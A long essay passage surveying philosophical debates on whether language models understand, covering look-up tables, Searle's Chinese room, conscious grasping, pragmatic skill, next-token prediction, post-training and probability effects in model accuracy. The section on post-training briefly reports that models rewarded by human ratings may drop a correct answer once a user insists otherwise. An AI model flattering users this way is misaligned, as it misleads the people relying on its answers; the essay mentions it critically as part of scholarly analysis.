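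Leyton-Brown and Shoham also count looking something up in a precise table as an explanation. If you ask whether John works for a company, "I checked its list of employees" is a good answer, and the examiner learns from it that the agent can answer the same question about anyone else. For them, an explanation is a method that covers many questions at once. It need not rest on a theory and make sense of why something happens, as de Regt's explanations do.

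### The table returns in 2026

Block's argument came up again when the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, that AI does have it. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they distinguish three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two. They rely on behaviour because, with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous). They also say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. That turns the central demand of the internal-model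 view into an ability to answer w-questions.

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could do any task that involves typing and would not be "in the least intelligent". He called the reply about the table's size "true but beside the point". Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says we should also use everything else we know. You can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop is real, but if you learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, you would be right to look more closely. Similarly, how engineers built a machine is relevant to what its answers show.

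The look-up table is a good argument against treating behaviour as the only evidence. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but that assumes language models are unintelligent. The table shows at most that some possible system could give the right answers without intelligence. To find out whether a language model is like that, we would have to know how it produces its answers.

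Three other critics, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, also replied to the commentary in Nature. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that a high benchmark score is different from flexibility in the real world. In a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro says that people who claim AI has reached general intelligence have redefined the term, which originally meant robustness, generalization and reliability, as behaviour that matches benchmarks. According to Capraro, they also confuse benchmark scores with the capability to handle novelty, and ignore that the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines". Someone who holds the ability view can accept the point about novelty and write harder tests. The point about pipelines is Block's, and no test could settle it if two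 systems gave the same answers to everything.

The critics' preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, acknowledges that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. A list of known answers can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so retrieval alone doesn't explain these successes.

A common fallback is that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between examples they have seen, as LOOK-UP does when it averages the entries for two and three seconds. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one contributor said that there are strong theoretical reasons to believe this, and another replied that the idea is hard to apply to language models. With a single quantity such as time, 2.5 clearly lies between 2 and 3. But a typical input to a neural network consists of hundreds of numbers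 or more, and Freeborn describes a result that almost no new input of this size lies between the training examples in the same sense. By that standard, nearly everything a network does with new inputs is extrapolation, whether its answers are right or wrong.

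## Whether understanding requires consciousness or goals

Block's machine retrieves stored replies, so it shows at most that one kind of program could give good answers without intelligence. A year before Block, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding, however the program works.

### The man in the Chinese room

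Searle had in mind programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, you expect the answer no, although the story doesn't state this. Some researchers claimed that a program that could answer such questions literally understood the story.

Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

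1. The man in the room follows the program's rules and answers as well as a native speaker.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. Nothing in the rules, or in following them, supplies the understanding he lacks.
4. So a computer that follows the same rules doesn't understand Chinese either.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside him, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, and Searle concludes that no system inside him would either.

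That last step is doubtful. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console may run out of memory while the laptop has plenty. Similarly, the system the man runs in his head could understand Chinese even though he doesn't. This doesn't show that the system does understand, and Searle objects that the only reason to think so is that it gives the right answers. He adds that his stomach would then understand things too, since we can also describe digestion as information processing. The ability view doesn't imply this, because a stomach can't answer questions.

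Someone who accepts the constitutive claim, that understanding consists in performing well, rejects the third premise. They can accept the second premise and explain it by the man's inability to translate the story into English, tell a friend what happened in it, or order a meal in Chinese when he is hungry. The system can answer questions about the story, so on this view it understands the story to that extent.

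Searle's argument is compatible with the evidential claim, that performance is a sign of understanding. He says that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to think it had a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. Since we know from the start that a language model runs a program, no score on the test that Barman and colleagues propose would persuade him that it understands. One objection is that we know only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

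Searle thinks a machine could understand if it had the same power to produce understanding as a brain, and that Martians might have this power with a different chemistry. But he doesn't say what gives brains this power. Chen and colleagues suggest that conscious experience may be part of what makes the Chinese room example persuasive, because reading Chinese as a native speaker is presumably a different experience from matching shapes.

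### Three senses of understanding

The philosopher David Chalmers separates the experience of understanding from two other things people may mean by the word. He spoke about varieties of understanding in Montreal in June 2024. His abstract, in UQAM's *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (2024), also connects the topic to whether AI systems are conscious and have moral status. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) summarises the three senses, and the table applies them to falling bodies.

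| Sense | You understand falling bodies if you | How to find out whether a machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | can explain why they fall as they do | Ask why-questions |
| Use-based | can use what you know to answer questions and draw conclusions | Ask what-if questions and set problems |
| Phenomenal | have the experience of understanding them | Nobody has an agreed method |

Much of the dispute about language models disappears once we separate these senses. One person may say a model understands why a hammer falls more slowly on the Moon, because it explains this well and can handle new cases. Another may say it doesn't understand, because it experiences nothing. They can both be right, since the first means explanation and use and the second means experience. Which sense matters depends on why we ask. A physicist who wants help with a problem needs a system that can explain and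 draw conclusions, while someone who wonders whether we could wrong the system will care more about experience.

Separating the senses of "understanding" doesn't settle what it takes to explain something, or whether a being without experience could really explain anything. Defays asks whether producing an explanation implies grasping it. This is the look-up table problem again, and it can arise even if nobody mentions consciousness. Searle was impatient with critics who distinguished kinds and degrees of understanding. He accepted their distinctions but replied that a programmed computer, like his car, understands "exactly nothing".

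### Grasping the size of the Sun

You may know that the Sun's volume is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. You can work out from this that its radius is more than 100,000 kilometres, and that it would make a bad tennis ball. But do you grasp how big it is? Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, thinks not, because if the number had one more zero, nothing in what runs through your mind would be different. It is easier to grasp how much bigger the Sun is than the Earth, about 1.3 million times by volume, if you picture a basketball next to an apple seed. Bourget's argument can be put like this:

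1. People can draw the right conclusions from a fact without grasping it.
2. When they come to grasp it, their conscious experience changes.
3. The best explanation is that grasping a fact consists in experiencing it consciously, not in being able to draw conclusions from it.
4. Understanding requires grasping.
5. So understanding requires conscious experience.

In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney accepts Bourget's argument against explaining grasping in terms of inferences, and describes grasping as matching what we think about with what we experience.

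Bourget also has a mathematical objection to measuring someone's grasp of a fact by the share of its consequences they can infer. Every fact has infinitely many consequences and a brain can infer only finitely many, so the share is always zero. If we imagine perfect reasoners instead, the share is always 100 per cent. But a test can avoid this problem by giving some consequences more weight than others. If the first question counts for half the marks, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on, someone who can answer only the first ten gets 99.9 per cent. Experts would have to choose the weights, as they would for any benchmark.

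Suppose a physicist, Vera, correctly calculates and explains how electrons move in a magnetic field and answers every what-if question about it, but never has any sense of insight. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget distinguishes grasping from an "aha!" feeling, since people can have that feeling without grasping anything. So the missing insight doesn't count against Vera. To grasp the electrons' behaviour, she would have to consciously experience the behaviour itself, but Bourget is quite sure that people can't experience electrons or galaxies in this way. He guesses that we can experience roughly the things our prehistoric ancestors often had to think about.

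Bourget does allow for partial grasping. Vera may be able to experience some parts of what she knows, such as one thing causing another. The same is true of colleagues who have flashes of insight, and a colleague who pictures electrons as little balls may be worse off, because the picture is misleading. On Bourget's theory, every physicist grasps electrons only in part, so the theory gives no reason to single out Vera. Physicists would judge her by her explanations and predictions, which are as good as anyone's.

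The same goes for shapes that nobody can visualise. Bourget's example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, which he thinks most people can't fully grasp. Someone who has only watched an animation of a tesseract understands it less well than a mathematician who can prove that it has 16 corners and is bounded by eight cubes, and can work out the corresponding numbers for the five-dimensional version.

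Colour is a better example for Bourget. He quotes Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours. Nordby knew the physics of colour and the physiology of the eye, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He could understand why ripe tomatoes look red to other people without understanding what red looks like. These are two different things to understand, and only understanding the first is scientific understanding as philosophers of science usually mean it.

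Even where experience helps someone understand science, it may cause the understanding without being part of it. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that you can build an inner model of love only by experiencing it, but that your understanding consists of the model. Seeing a scale drawing of the Sun may work similarly. It might give a student the new ability to tell at a glance that a picture with ten Earths across the Sun is wrong, since the correct number is about 109, and a test could check for that ability.

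Barman and colleagues go further and say that psychological states are neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. They cite Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but those are about the feeling of understanding, which Bourget also considers unreliable. The experiments don't test whether someone must consciously experience the thing understood, so they are no evidence against his theory. The examples of the electron and the tesseract are stronger evidence, because people explain both successfully without being able to experience them.

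### Skills that deserve credit

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, adds a requirement about how people came to be able to do what they do. Pragmatic understanding is the kind that shows in skilful action. In Stuart's definition, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if the agent:

- has the skills to manipulate the system or its parts robustly and successfully to achieve the agent's goals; and
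- is responsible, in a way that deserves praise, for having gained those skills.

Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. People with excellent eyesight see more detail in an X-ray, but they don't understand more, because they did nothing to earn their eyesight. A radiologist's ability to find tumours is a skill, because the radiologist learned it through deliberate practice and controls how to scan and judge the image. Skills can also concern theories, so a physicist who is good at using quantum mechanics understands what one can do with its concepts. Even chemists who believed in phlogiston could understand combustion in this way, if they were skilled at producing and measuring it.

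People can increase their pragmatic understanding by using AI as a tool. An AI model can make a scientist's thinking more powerful and better focused, as a hammer does for a carpenter's blows. Scientists who learn to build or use such a model gain skills with it and, through it, with whatever they are studying.

AI can also be a collaborator in the limited sense that it can make relevant contributions nobody else on a team would have made, even if it shows no leadership. Stuart's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A laboratory that uses it can have some pragmatic understanding of protein folding if some of its members have the relevant skills and are responsible for having them. The program contributes only abilities, and Stuart thinks no number of abilities could add up to responsibility without the people.

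The argument that AI systems can't have such understanding themselves has six steps:

1. Pragmatic understanding requires skills that the agent is responsible for having.
2. To be responsible, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them.
3. Current and near-future AI systems don't meet these conditions, because they don't act from purposes, reasons or desires.
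4. So they have no pragmatic understanding.
5. Explaining something scientifically often takes pragmatic understanding, such as mastery of the concepts in the explanation.
6. So in many cases they can't have explanatory understanding either.

If this is right, a language model could answer every question Barman and colleagues ask and still not understand, because it would have shown abilities but not skills.

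### Agents that work for hours

The argument depends on its third premise, which Stuart calls controversial. He adopts it as the majority view in the philosophy of AI, citing works from 2007 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. One of his main reasons for it is that algorithms are sets of rules, and rules are not agents. But even if rules can't act, a system running them might, just as an orchestra makes sound by playing a silent score. His other main reason is that the symbols inside a computer have no connection to real things, which depends on whether words learned from text alone can have meaning.

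AI systems that work on long tasks with tools make the premise harder to defend. Suppose a physicist asks one to find why a simulation of falling bodies gives the wrong times. The system lists possible causes, changes one setting at a time, reruns the simulation, drops the explanations that fail and stops when the times are right. Before it deletes a file, it checks whether another program needs it. We can predict its next step much better from its goal than from a list of its parameters. It also has a kind of control, since it would have acted differently if a test had given a different result.

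Stuart suggests that future research look for counterparts of control and awareness in machines. If the counterparts in this example are enough, the third premise is false for such systems. Someone could insist that awareness must be conscious, but then the argument depends on consciousness rather than goals.

The physicist chose the goal, but supervisors often choose their students' goals too. A more important difference is how the system got its abilities. Its training resembles practice, but the system didn't set out to improve, and Stuart holds that nobody can program a skill into something. So the system may pursue goals and still not deserve credit for pursuing them well.

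Understanding probably doesn't depend on deserving credit, though. Suppose two physicists explain, calculate and design experiments equally well, but one studied for ten years and the other got these abilities overnight from a pill. Only the first deserves praise, but it would be odd to say that the second understands no physics. Stuart himself accepts that there may be a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise, as when an adult learns a new traffic sign, although he thinks it still takes a skill.

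He worries that if we didn't require responsibility, we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with achievements, because their abilities far exceed ours. The ability view excludes them from scientific understanding for another reason: they can't explain a phenomenon or say how it would change under other conditions.

Barman and colleagues require much less of an agent than Stuart does. They count something as an agent if it is partly autonomous, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them, even if it has no intentions. A language model that answers a single question fits this description loosely, since it adapts only to the text it receives. The system that repairs the simulation fits it better. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up might fit it too, which Searle would take as a warning, because he thinks a theory that gives thermostats beliefs must be false.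 But Barman and colleagues use agency only to decide who can take the test, and the thermostat would fail every question. In Stuart's account, a system that isn't an agent doesn't understand, however well it answers.

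## The objection that language models only predict the next token

Stuart's objection concerns how an agent acquired its abilities. A more common objection, that language models only predict the next token, also concerns their origins. Barman and colleagues respond in one sentence, saying that nobody should dismiss these models "out of hand" because they allegedly "guess the next word". But people use this objection to make at least four arguments, about what training can produce, whether text can supply meaning, whether text can reveal causes, and whether the models reason. A good reply to one may not answer the others.

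### What the training objective rewards

The simplest argument has two premises: developers train a language model only to predict text, and a system trained to do one thing can do only that thing. If both are true, a model can't explain why bodies fall. It can only produce words likely to follow the question.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer the objection with a deliberately silly analogy. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, so by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers" and can't do physics. A simple objective can evidently produce a complicated system. They admit the analogy is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of web pages and may have encouraged thinking more. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*,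 also attribute the objection to misconceptions about optimisation.

A training objective determines what counts as success but not how a system achieves it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) suggests that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a system predict the words of a physics textbook.

Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for learning the law of falling bodies. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "a stone falling for 3 s covers 44 metres", and that the number is a single token. The training penalty in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that knows only that a two-digit number follows will spread its probability evenly over the 90 possibilities, for a penalty of log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A model that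 gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent has a penalty of only 0.15 bits.

This doesn't prove that any model has learned the law. If the sentence occurs often, storing it works just as well as learning the law. As with the programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two strategies give different answers on new cases, such as a fall of 3.7 seconds. Filling the gap between stored distances gives 68 metres, which is close but still a wrong prediction if the text has the correct 67. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, notes that developers generally delete repeated sentences from the training text, which makes storage less useful. Training can still settle on a poor solution, and the text may contain too few falls for learning the law to improve prediction much.

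The objective also rewards predicting people's mistakes and shortcuts. Many writers round g to 10, which makes the distance 45 metres. Suppose a share y of N sentences give 44 and the rest give 45, and the model gives 44 a probability of x and 45 a probability of 1 − x. The total penalty is

−N[y log x + (1 − y) log(1 − x)]

Pietsch shows that a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80 per cent of the sentences give 44, a model that assigns 44 a probability of 80 per cent has an average penalty of 0.72 bits. A model that assigns it 99 per cent has a higher penalty, 1.34 bits, although 44 is the better answer. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they argue that indirect pressure may be enough.

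They also draw on theories in which an inner state represents whatever it was selected to track. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. These states helped toads catch more flies, so they represent small, dark, moving things. Training similarly keeps the parameter settings that reduce the penalty. If a state that tracks the strength of gravity helps reduce the penalty, then tracking gravity is its function, even though the objective is defined only in terms of tokens.

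### Whether text can supply meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much of it there is. We can set out their reasoning in four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what someone intends to communicate with it.
2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
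3. Nobody can learn a relation from just one of the two things it connects.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

This is narrower than the slogan, because *Climbing towards NLU* uses "language model" only for systems trained on nothing but predicting strings.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can imitate one of them. It has never seen a tree, but it uses the word "tree" plausibly. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus would not understand the description, because it has no way to connect the words to the world.

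In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that this was only one part of their criticism, which also covered the models' size, the origins of their training data and the harms of human-like text. People have since come to use the phrase as a general verdict on language models.

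The octopus argument is compatible with the ability view, because Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and examiners can give it that test. The octopus is also at an unusual disadvantage, since nobody on the cable has mentioned catapults before, whereas a language model has probably read many descriptions of how they work. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this, and they have no firm opinion about what the octopus understands.

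In experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, could connect words to something new. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of which positions counted as north or east. GPT-3 could then identify south and west, including in rotated grids and grids of other sizes. When they gave it numerical codes for shades of red, it could match codes to shades of blue. It had learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the grids and codes. This didn't teach it what red looks like, but Nordby, the vision scientist who saw no colours, never learned that either.

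Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that relations between words can never be enough for understanding. Nissani describes a language as a one-to-one map from concepts to words. People learn the concepts, the words and the map, while a language model learns only the probability of each word in each context. Nissani imagines intelligent ants whose world is so different from ours that they share none of our concepts. The ants have the same number of concepts as we do, happen to use the same words for them, and use each word with the same probability in each context. Training on ant text would therefore produce the same model as training on human text, so nothing in the model could determine whether "stone" means stones or something in the ants' world.

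Nissani acknowledges the simplifications, such as ignoring synonyms and assuming that all members of a community learn the same concepts. The doubtful step is the one that makes the probabilities match. Nissani defends it with the principle that whatever exists is possible. But the fact that human language has these probabilities shows only that some language can have them, not that a language about a completely different world can. Humans write that bodies fall about 5, 20 and 44 metres in one, two and three seconds. Ant text would need two other quantities related in the same way, and a counterpart for every other regularity in physics, cooking and law, so the two worlds would have a great deal in common.

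If they did match, causal history could still determine what the words are about. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a photograph of an identical twin is a picture of that twin and not the other, although it resembles both. Similarly, people who had seen stones wrote about them, and their writing shaped the model, so a causal chain leads from stones to the model. This helps explain what a model's words refer to, but it doesn't show that the model understands anything, since the photograph also has a causal link to the twin and can't answer questions about her.

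The second step of Bender and Koller's argument is false of many current models, because developers train them on images as well as text. Titus (2024) argues in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* that this makes little difference. Titus holds that a system understands meanings only if those meanings help to explain why it behaves as it does. Language models fail this condition, in Titus's view, because their success depends on a correlation between where words occur in text and what they mean, which exists because people use words meaningfully. Titus argues that training on images only adds statistics about which captions go with which images, and that the fine-tuning that produced ChatGPT doesn't help either.

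Tool use is harder for Titus to dismiss. Suppose a system predicts that a light ball will fall 44 metres in three seconds, reads from a sensor that it fell 38, and revises its model to include air resistance. The correction came from a measurement rather than from what people tend to write. Titus's distinction between meaning and statistics is also hard to draw from a system's outputs alone, because the statistics include the probability of the next word in any string, and a system that worked out every fall from the law would match those probabilities too. Titus accepts that experiments on a model's inner workings could settle the matter, but in 2023 found the existing results unconvincing.

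### Whether text can reveal causes

The third argument is that a language model can answer what-if questions only by repeating answers it has already read, because these questions are about causes, and the correlations between words in its training text don't establish causes. Similarly, a falling barometer often comes before a storm, but someone who had only a list of barometer readings and storms might not know that pushing the needle down won't make it rain.

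Pietsch argues that training does identify causes, by a method much like experiment. If you want to know which switch controls a lamp, you flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference, and it has medieval roots. Text offers similar comparisons. Pietsch's example involves translating "dog" and "cat", but falling bodies work equally well:

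| Training sentence | Missing number |
|---|---|
| On Earth, a stone that falls for 2 s covers … metres | 20 |
| On Earth, a brick that falls for 2 s covers … metres | 20 |
| On the Moon, a stone that falls for 2 s covers … metres | 3 |
| On Earth, a stone that falls for 3 s covers … metres | 44 |

A model that ignores the difference between the Earth and the Moon can't give the right answer a high probability in both the first sentence and the third, so its penalty goes up. The same happens if it ignores the time, or predicts that a brick will fall further than a stone. As training reduces the penalty, it gradually separates the words that make a difference from those that don't.

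Pietsch thinks this also protects a model from misleading correlations. Rain makes streets wet. Suppose raincoats correctly indicate a wet street 95 per cent of the time. A model that relied on raincoats alone would have an average penalty of about 0.29 bits, and one that relied on rain would have almost none, so training favours relying on rain, the cause.

The method needs varied text, as Pietsch acknowledges. If writers described only stones on Earth and feathers on the Moon, a model couldn't tell whether the place or the object made the difference. The sentences it compares must also be alike in every other relevant respect.

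Rain is a better guide than raincoats only when the text mentions rain. If a story says only that everyone in the street was wearing a raincoat, the model should rely on the raincoats and predict "wet". It should not do so if the story says that a shop is giving away raincoats on a sunny day. A list of correlations might never reveal this difference, but people do write stories like the second one. They also report experiments, describe repairs that failed, and state that one thing causes another. Text therefore contains much more causal information than a list of barometer readings, and more than the third argument assumes.

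Pietsch argues from how training works and does not measure what models have learned. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Musker and Pavlick tested GPT-4. In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, John later uses the object on another spill, and the question is whether the object is a mop. Psychologists had found that people's answers depend on why someone made the object, what it is like and how someone uses it, and that the maker's purpose matters less once the object's structure is clear. GPT-4's answers changed in much the same way when the researchers altered these details, but Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that it had a causal model of mops.

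### Whether the process counts as reasoning

In 2023, Floridi objected that language models work differently from brains and that they don't reason. Floridi, Morley and colleagues develop the second objection in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). They concentrate on abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. If you find footprints by the window and your laptop gone, you might consider whether a burglar took it or a friend borrowed it and left by the window, and choose the explanation that fits the facts better. Good reasoners then check their choice. Floridi and his colleagues argue that a language model only continues the text with likely tokens. They think its answers look like abduction because it has absorbed the form of human explanations, although it hasn't performed any abduction.

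Suppose you ask a model why your car won't start on a cold morning. It suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, and settles on the battery. According to Floridi and colleagues, it gives this answer because people usually explain car trouble that way. They expect such a model to miss unusual causes, and to offer an explanation when a person would admit to not knowing.

They also consider the objection that GPT-4 outscored people on some reasoning tests. They reply that it may have been trained on many similar puzzles and could fail on one with a new twist. This is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it without deciding what reasoning is. Models have already solved open problems in mathematics, which counts against the claim.

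An example from Floridi and colleagues points to a weakness in the argument. Jones tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit if it lands heads. His clothes seem random to a stranger, but anyone who has seen the coin can predict them. They conclude that whether a process is random can depend on how we describe it. Similarly, saying that a model chooses likely tokens describes only the last step, not the computation that made "battery" likely. The software can be set to choose the most probable token every time. This removes chance from the writing but leaves the network's calculations unchanged, so whether they amount to reasoning can't depend on chance.

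Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Floridi and colleagues say that this doesn't change their verdict, because GPT-5.1, which was current when they wrote, produced its reasoning as tokens too. But those tokens may contain the comparison of hypotheses that Floridi and colleagues say is missing. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a study of how reasoning models judge the likelihood of everyday events, reports that the models regularly weighed alternative scenarios in a sample of 100 chains. They also tended to write more about questions on which people disagreed, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The length of their reasoning correlated more weakly with how long people took to answer, at most 0.25, and the models' judgements still differed from people's. So the models do something like comparing hypotheses, though not quite as people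 do.

A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models that write down the current state of a problem, such as an intermediate equation, at different intervals. Models that wrote down the state frequently reached correct answers only through correct steps when their reasoning was left undisturbed. When researchers disturbed the reasoning of models that rarely wrote it down, these models tended to reach correct answers through incorrect steps, which suggests that they had recognised the type of problem. They may instead have reasoned step by step and skipped the disturbed parts. Both groups of models produced one token after another, so we can't tell which kind of process a model uses from the fact that it predicts tokens.

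### What post-training changes

A deployed model still computes probabilities for the next token, but its developers have trained it to do more than predict. Suppose they reward it with 1 point for answering that the stone falls 44 metres and 0 points for 45. A model that gives 44 in 80 per cent of its answers, as the training text does, earns 0.8 points on average. It can earn a full point by always giving 44, because the reward doesn't depend on how often writers round g to 10. The probabilities now determine what the model will write, and they aren't really predictions any more, since there is no existing text for them to match.

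Hussain and colleagues say the claim that language models are trained only to predict the next token is often false, although pre-training still used most of the data and computing power when they wrote. Lin adds that post-training adjusts the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a filter on top of an unchanged model.

This removes the first premise of the argument from training. It also weakens the arguments about meaning and causes, at least when the reward depends on something other than text. If a model writes a program and gets a reward only when the program works, it learns from the results of its own actions as well as from people's descriptions of theirs. Post-training does little to weaken the argument about reasoning, because the model still works by producing tokens.

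Rewards can also lead a model away from the truth. Developers who train a model on people's ratings reward the answers people like, and Floridi and colleagues note that users often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A model trained this way might change its answer from 44 metres to 45 as soon as a user insisted on it.

### Two defences that pull apart

Barman and colleagues answer all four arguments by saying that how a model produces its answers is irrelevant to whether it understands. Goldstein and Levinstein, Pietsch, and Keller and Eisenmann think that a model's inner workings do matter, and that the slogan describes them poorly. They cite, among other things, evidence that models have inner states that carry information about the world.

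These two defences can lead to opposite verdicts, though people often use them together. Suppose a model with an excellent score in physics turned out to be a huge look-up table. If the test covered the subject properly, Barman and colleagues would have no reason to revise their judgement of the model's understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein might have to revise theirs, because they accept that memorisation could rule out representation if representing the world requires a robust model of it. Now suppose a model contained an accurate representation of gravity but hardly ever used it in its answers. The defence based on representation could give the model some credit, but Barman and colleagues would give it a low score.

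The first defence stands whatever researchers find inside the model, but it won't persuade anyone who holds the internal-model view. The second might persuade them, but later discoveries could undermine it. Nobody can reasonably cite the inner workings when they look impressive and dismiss them as irrelevant otherwise.

Even someone who relies on the first defence has reason to care about next-token prediction, because it helps show where a model is likely to fail.

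### Unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use the training objective to predict what language models do well, much as biologists explain an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors faced. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried food. Similarly, a system trained to predict internet text should do best when the task is common and the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer and makes probability irrelevant.

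They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4's results include the following:

| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shifted message | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
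| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | Common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version of the rules | 23% |
| Encode a message by shifting letters | The message is a likely sentence | 21% | The message is an unlikely string of words | 11% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it turned the same sentence into a fluent remark about not being ready for the apocalypse. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked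 to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They found large improvements, especially on rare versions of tasks. When o1 had to form an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, its accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.9 per cent, though it wrote far more reasoning tokens.

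Probability still affected o1's accuracy, which on shifted messages ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model seemed to sort words into reverse alphabetical order as easily as into alphabetical order, but when the researchers made every word begin with the letter i, it did substantially better at alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text may have an advantage both while the model writes its reasoning and when it chooses between possible answers. They propose letting models run program code for such tasks, since a program shifts the letters of an unlikely sentence as reliably as those of a likely one.

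These tests are from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The tests do show that rewarding correct answers can reduce the influence of next-token prediction without removing it. o1 may still have understood the cipher, because people also find familiar sentences easier to read than random words, and 47 per cent is far too high for guessing. But its grasp of the rule was less reliable than its best results suggested.

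The same weakness could affect a physics test. Textbooks often use examples of stones falling on the Earth or the Moon, but rarely on a planet where g is 7.3 m/s². A stone there falls about 33 metres in three seconds, and a model that has fully learned how distance depends on gravity should give that answer as reliably as it gives 44 metres for the Earth.

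## Whether the right internal model is required

Suppose one language model predicts how far a stone falls as reliably on a planet where g is 7.3 m/s² as on Earth, and another does not. According to the internal-model view, the first model does equally well on both planets because it contains a representation of how distance depends on gravity, while the second has only stored fragments about familiar places. On this view, understanding is having such a representation, which usually produces good answers. Researchers can now look for these representations in neural networks, which are much easier to examine and alter inside than a student's head.

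### Concepts and facts

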